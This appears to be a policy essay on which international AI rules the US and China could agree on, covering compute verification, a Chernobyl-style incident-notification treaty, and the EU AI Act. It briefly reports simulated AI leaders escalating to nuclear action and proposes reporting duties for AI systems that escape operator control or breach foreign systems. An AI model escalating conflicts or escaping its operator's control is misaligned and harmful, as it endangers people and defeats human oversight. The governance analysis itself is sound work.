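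The network cannot decide what happens when a model fails the test. For that, the governments that host the leading developers would have to agree on a threshold and make a body responsible for checking it and responding to breaches. That body could be quite small. Cihon and colleagues point out that centralisation could be limited to a few high-risk uses or to computing hardware. Standards and the use of AI in schools and hospitals could stay with the institutions that already deal with them.

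## Which international rules can be made under these conditions?

The United States and China are a long way from agreeing on a threshold for dangerous models, but other rules require less of them.

Because the balance of power is unstable, a rule has a better chance of being adopted if it burdens the leader and the follower about equally, and would still do so if they changed places. A duty to report accidents is equally embarrassing for either side, whereas a ceiling on computing power mainly hurts whoever is ahead.

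Because American and Chinese officials seldom meet to discuss AI, rules should have few parties and simple procedures. If two delegations meet once or twice a year, a dispute over what "significant" means could last until the next summit. Simple procedures probably matter more than having few parties. A treaty among a hundred states can work if each state owes duties only to the states it has harmed, because no state has to wait for the rest.

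Because governments are slow to learn from evidence, international rules should require them to reconsider those rules periodically. A rule with a review date stays in force if the parties disagree, whereas a rule with an expiry clause lapses unless they renew it. An expiry clause makes an imperfect rule easier to sign but also easier to lose. New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and its limits expired with it. A known expiry date also tempts each side to cheat shortly beforehand, when little of the agreement is left to lose. It is safer to put expiry dates on numbers that technology will overtake, such as thresholds, and only review dates on duties such as reporting.

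### Five rules, from easiest to hardest

The ranking below is a judgement based on how much trust each rule requires and how badly a party would suffer if the other side cheated.

| Rule | Trust needed | How a party could check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Low | The affected state may detect the incident itself | Defining an incident |
| Shared testing methods | Low, except for tests of dangerous abilities | Repeat the tests on released models | A good test can reveal what to build |
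| Human control of nuclear use | Moderate, because cheating gains little | No known method | Defining control |
| Limits on specified dangerous capabilities | High | Test models before release | No test proves that an ability is absent |
| Caps on compute | Very high | Count chips and inspect data centres | Unequal costs and hidden computing |

Shared testing methods come second because much of the work has already been done. The network of government institutes has agreed on some methods, and Chinese developers test for similar dangers, although China is outside the network. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, cites the Shanghai AI Lab, whose framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. Each country could agree on how to report such tests without losing its position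 in the race.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons ranks above limits that inspectors could partly check, even though it is impossible to verify, because few leaders would want to break it. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and China joined the United States in the Lima statement, which leaves Russia as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not done so. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but sudden escalation is a good reason for governments to want the rule.

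Limits on dangerous capabilities are harder to set, even though governments name similar dangers. GCSP lists four: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. In May 2026 Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Keeping the models from them would eventually mean not publishing the models' weights. That would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese developers rely on publication to win users abroad.

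Caps on compute come last because a successful cheat could gain the most, although chips are easier to count than abilities.

### What inspectors can check

Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that experts developed equipment to measure the neutrons each missile emitted, which differed because the missiles carried different warheads. There is no comparable way to measure what an AI model will do.

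| Method | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are and roughly how much they can compute | In use |
| Records of chip sales and cloud customers | Who owns or rents computing power | In use, though smugglers evade it |
| Inspectors at data centres | Numbers of chips and operators' logs | Feasible now, but no AI agreement provides for it |
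| Tests of a model's abilities | What testers manage to get the model to do | In use, but can miss abilities |
| Chips that report where they are or how they are used | Diversion and unauthorised use | Not available at scale |
| Limits built into chips | Whether a training run exceeds a ceiling | Mostly research |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Why a model behaves as it does | Research; not yet accepted as proof |

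*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods into a "pause button" that would stop very large training runs. The scheme would register chips, track them from factory to user, and build in limits on the amount of computation or on how many chips can work together. Under "offline licensing", a chip would need its permit renewed to keep running. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

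Simple arithmetic can still do some of the work. Developers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and GCSP sees governments converging on 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as the range in which a model deserves special scrutiny. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so the whole site manages

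81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

At that rate, a training run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days and 10²⁷ in about a year. An outside observer could therefore be fairly confident that this site alone had not broken a 10²⁷ limit in its first six months. The observer could not rule out that it had broken a 10²⁶ limit, because satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split a run between several sites.

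Inspectors would have to go inside to settle such doubts. The START I treaty of 1991 allowed each side to station inspectors permanently at some of the other's facilities. Wasil and colleagues recount that these inspectors could check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a restricted item. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could similarly record chips entering and leaving. This would be easier to accept than access to models because it would not reveal the code, but it would miss undeclared sites.

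A compute limit also becomes outdated quickly. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could use 10²⁷ FLOP to build what would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ when the treaty began. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do with less computation. That would work within one jurisdiction, but two rivals would have to renegotiate the threshold each time. An expiry date would at least prevent them from relying on an obsolete limit.

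### How Chernobyl led to a treaty in five months

Incident notification is the easiest of the five rules to agree on, and it has a good precedent. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft an agreement on early warning. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) lists experts from 62 states, including both superpowers as well as Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. The experts met on 21 July and agreed on a text by 15 August.

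Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency.

The drafters could work from the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which appeared more than a year before the accident and followed experts' 1982 recommendations. They also did not need to know why the reactor had exploded. Soviet experts explained the cause at an IAEA review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, ten days after the drafting ended. A duty to warn neighbours is useful whatever the cause, and it does not require anyone to close a reactor.

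The speed also limited what the convention covers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the conference turned aside efforts to require disclosure of nuclear weapons accidents and to lower the threshold for reporting accidents. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires governments to report only a release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible for the accident first judges whether the release meets this test. Reporting other accidents is voluntary.

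Russia has twice shown how much discretion this leaves to states. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium-106. Russia's own weather service measured 986 times the usual level near the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). ENSREG's *2017* places the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals. European nuclear regulators asked to take measurements on site and received no positive answer. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice without agreeing on the source. The quantities reaching Europe were small, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone even if there had been an accident.

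The 2019 case is harder to defend. An explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Russia's nuclear corporation. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that when the IAEA asked about it, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. Several Russian stations in an international network that detects nuclear tests had also stopped sending data. Yet the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and in 1986 the five nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, said they would voluntarily apply it to all nuclear activities (*International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2017). Russia also said that radiation was at its natural level, which would have been a better legal argument.

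### An incident agreement for AI

The convention's structure needs only a few changes to suit AI. The right-hand column is a proposal, and no government has adopted it.

| Element | Nuclear convention | Possible AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release from listed activities that could matter to another state's safety | An AI system enters or damages a computer system in another state without permission, or escapes its operator's control and could do so; or someone steals a frontier model |
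| Contact points | One per state, available at all hours; the IAEA keeps the list | One technical office per state, available at all hours, with a monthly test message |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours for the developer to tell its government, and another 24 for the government to tell the affected state |
| Content | Time, place, activity, cause, forecast and protective measures | Time, systems affected, how the AI got in, whether it is still active, and what the operator has done |
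| Secrets | The receiver may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence | Confidential by default; no model weights, training methods or attack code |
| Follow-up | Updates, and prompt replies to affected states "as far as is reasonably practicable" | Updates, replies within 24 hours, a joint review within 60 days, and a review of the agreement every two years |

The trigger for sending notices has to be narrow. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports over 7,900 documented AI risk incidents in 2024, using data from the OECD's monitor. If governments had to report all of them, contact points would send more than 20 notices a day and officials would stop reading them. GCSP's proposed definition includes "behaviours outside intended limits", which could cover a chatbot that is rude to a customer. Requiring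 an effect in another country is a better test because it limits notices to events that foreign officials can do something about.

Defining the trigger by its effects also closes the gap that Russia used in 2019. The duty applies whether the system belongs to an army, a company or a university, and the notice need not reveal the system's purpose. Governments would not report their own deliberate hacking, so the duty covers only acts that the operator did not intend. A spy agency could exploit this by calling an attack an accident, but the lie would be less useful because its government would then have to explain how the system got in and help remove it.

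The nuclear convention applies to private operators, since it covers "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction. For AI, each government would need a domestic law requiring developers to report to an office that can contact other countries. Reports in California and New York go to state offices, so the US government would need a federal reporting duty or an arrangement with the states.

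If a rule requires notice this quickly, the first notice will be incomplete. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has a system for industrial accidents with separate forms for an early warning, fuller information and a request for help. An AI agreement could use the same stages. The early warning would need to give only the time, the affected system and a telephone number, and the sender could correct it later without breaching the agreement.

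The duty to answer questions is the most important addition. The nuclear convention requires a state to respond to requests once it is providing information about an accident. This does not help much if the state never sends a notice, which was Europe's difficulty in 2017. In the AI version, a government that detects a suspicious intrusion could ask any other party about it and receive an answer within a day, even if the answer was "we know of nothing". An officer who later found contrary evidence could at least compare it with that statement.

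OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would have met the trigger, and under these deadlines the warning would have come 27 days earlier. OpenAI would still have taken weeks to notice the breach.

Fallout from a large nuclear accident reaches monitors abroad, so a government that hides the accident can expect to be found out. The AI agreement would depend more on honest reporting, because an intrusion by an AI agent is easier to hide. Both sides could still reasonably sign it, since if one failed to report an intrusion, the other would be no worse informed than it is today.

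The United States and China could attach these terms to the incident channel they have promised each other, and let other states join. The nuclear convention needed only three states to take effect. Its requirement that a party give a year's notice before withdrawing would also suit an AI agreement. The convention lets states take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they can opt out of this when they join. Two rivals would probably do better to leave courts out of the agreement and handle disagreements through the joint review.

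### Does rapid progress need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) use Chernobyl as one of their main examples in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis draws attention, gives a few officials unusual authority and weakens those who would normally block a decision. They do not want a crisis or expect one to produce good rules by itself, so they argue that governments should prepare while they have time.

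Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, known as Basel III. Poorer countries had little influence on these rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

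The other two cases are less encouraging. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain strengthened its own cyber response, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready. COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues count the pandemic as a failure and conclude that a crisis works best at prompting international governance when it harms all major powers, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions.

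These conditions are plausible but don't fit every case. Chernobyl's harm was concentrated in the Soviet Union and Europe, yet it led to a 1986 treaty that the United States also signed. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the cause was obvious and states could turn to respected experts and the IAEA. But when Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, the parties settled in 2015 for a non-binding declaration. The cost of each rule may explain the difference better. The 1986 treaty required states to notify others of an accident, while the Swiss amendment could have required expensive changes to existing reactors. An AI disaster could similarly make states more willing to report accidents without making them more willing to cap compute.

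A crisis can also produce bad rules quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism without defining terrorism, so governments could use the label against political opponents. The Council also expanded a list of people whose assets states had to freeze, and those on it had no effective way to contest the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of one of them, Yassin Kadi, because it violated his rights. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly adopt broad surveillance of computer users that would do little to prevent the next accident.

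Some shocks intensify a race. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to everyone, but it also showed Stalin the power of a weapon he did not have. If an AI system caused great damage, a rival government might mainly see how powerful such systems had become. The three detailed cases in the Chatham House paper provide little evidence about this risk because none involved a danger that was also a source of strategic advantage. They were also chosen to illustrate different responses, so they cannot show how often crises lead to rules.

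The practical advice still holds despite these objections. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, in which governments settle the main duties and terms in advance and include modules they can adapt to the particular crisis. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it.

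The Kigali Amendment followed years of negotiation under the Montreal Protocol rather than a crisis. The protocol already had members, a fund to help poorer countries, and restrictions on trade with outsiders. Manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals the amendment restricts, and developing countries were given later deadlines. The amendment is good evidence for preparing drafts and for dividing costs in a way each side can accept. It also suggests that governments can sometimes agree on rules without a disaster.

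Whether countries accept a draft depends heavily on who writes it. Chatham House suggests the UN Global Dialogue as a place for informal discussion and the network of testing institutes as a base for emergency teams. But the Dialogue meets for two days a year, and China does not belong to the network. Even if American allies had a draft ready when a crisis began, Beijing might see it as an attempt to exploit the crisis if they had written it alone. American and Chinese experts in unofficial talks could write a short notification text now, along with a version for a model that has escaped control. They should also rehearse using it to find out which words the two sides read differently.

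### Can one government's law do the job?

A government that can't get an international agreement can still pass a law that binds foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer, wherever based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover. No treaty on AI has comparable penalties. If companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, people outside Europe benefit too.

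European rules can spread abroad when companies apply them worldwide or when other governments copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels Effect". European privacy law spread in both ways, and Brazil, for example, modelled its own law on it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues find that the effect "has yet to materialize". They think many countries that might have copied Europe have turned away from strict regulation, turned to regional bodies, or sought closer ties with the United States or China.

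Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. South Korea has also passed a broad AI law, which according to GCSP uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point for the most powerful systems. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that. The Korean figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so it is weak evidence of European influence. Countries can arrive at similar rules because they face similar problems or borrow from several places.

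The EU's hesitation over its AI Act has also made the law harder to copy. Most of the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses, and by August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed later dates. It is sensible to delay a rule that nobody yet knows how to meet, but the delay gives other governments good reason to see how the Act works before imitating it.

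The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models are already in force and matter more for frontier AI, but they apply only in the European market. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and a developer can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of Europe or using it only inside the company. US controls on chips reach further, into data centres in Asia. But a rival has no reason to treat a law as a promise when one government can change it alone, so neither set of rules can replace an agreement in which both sides accept a limit.
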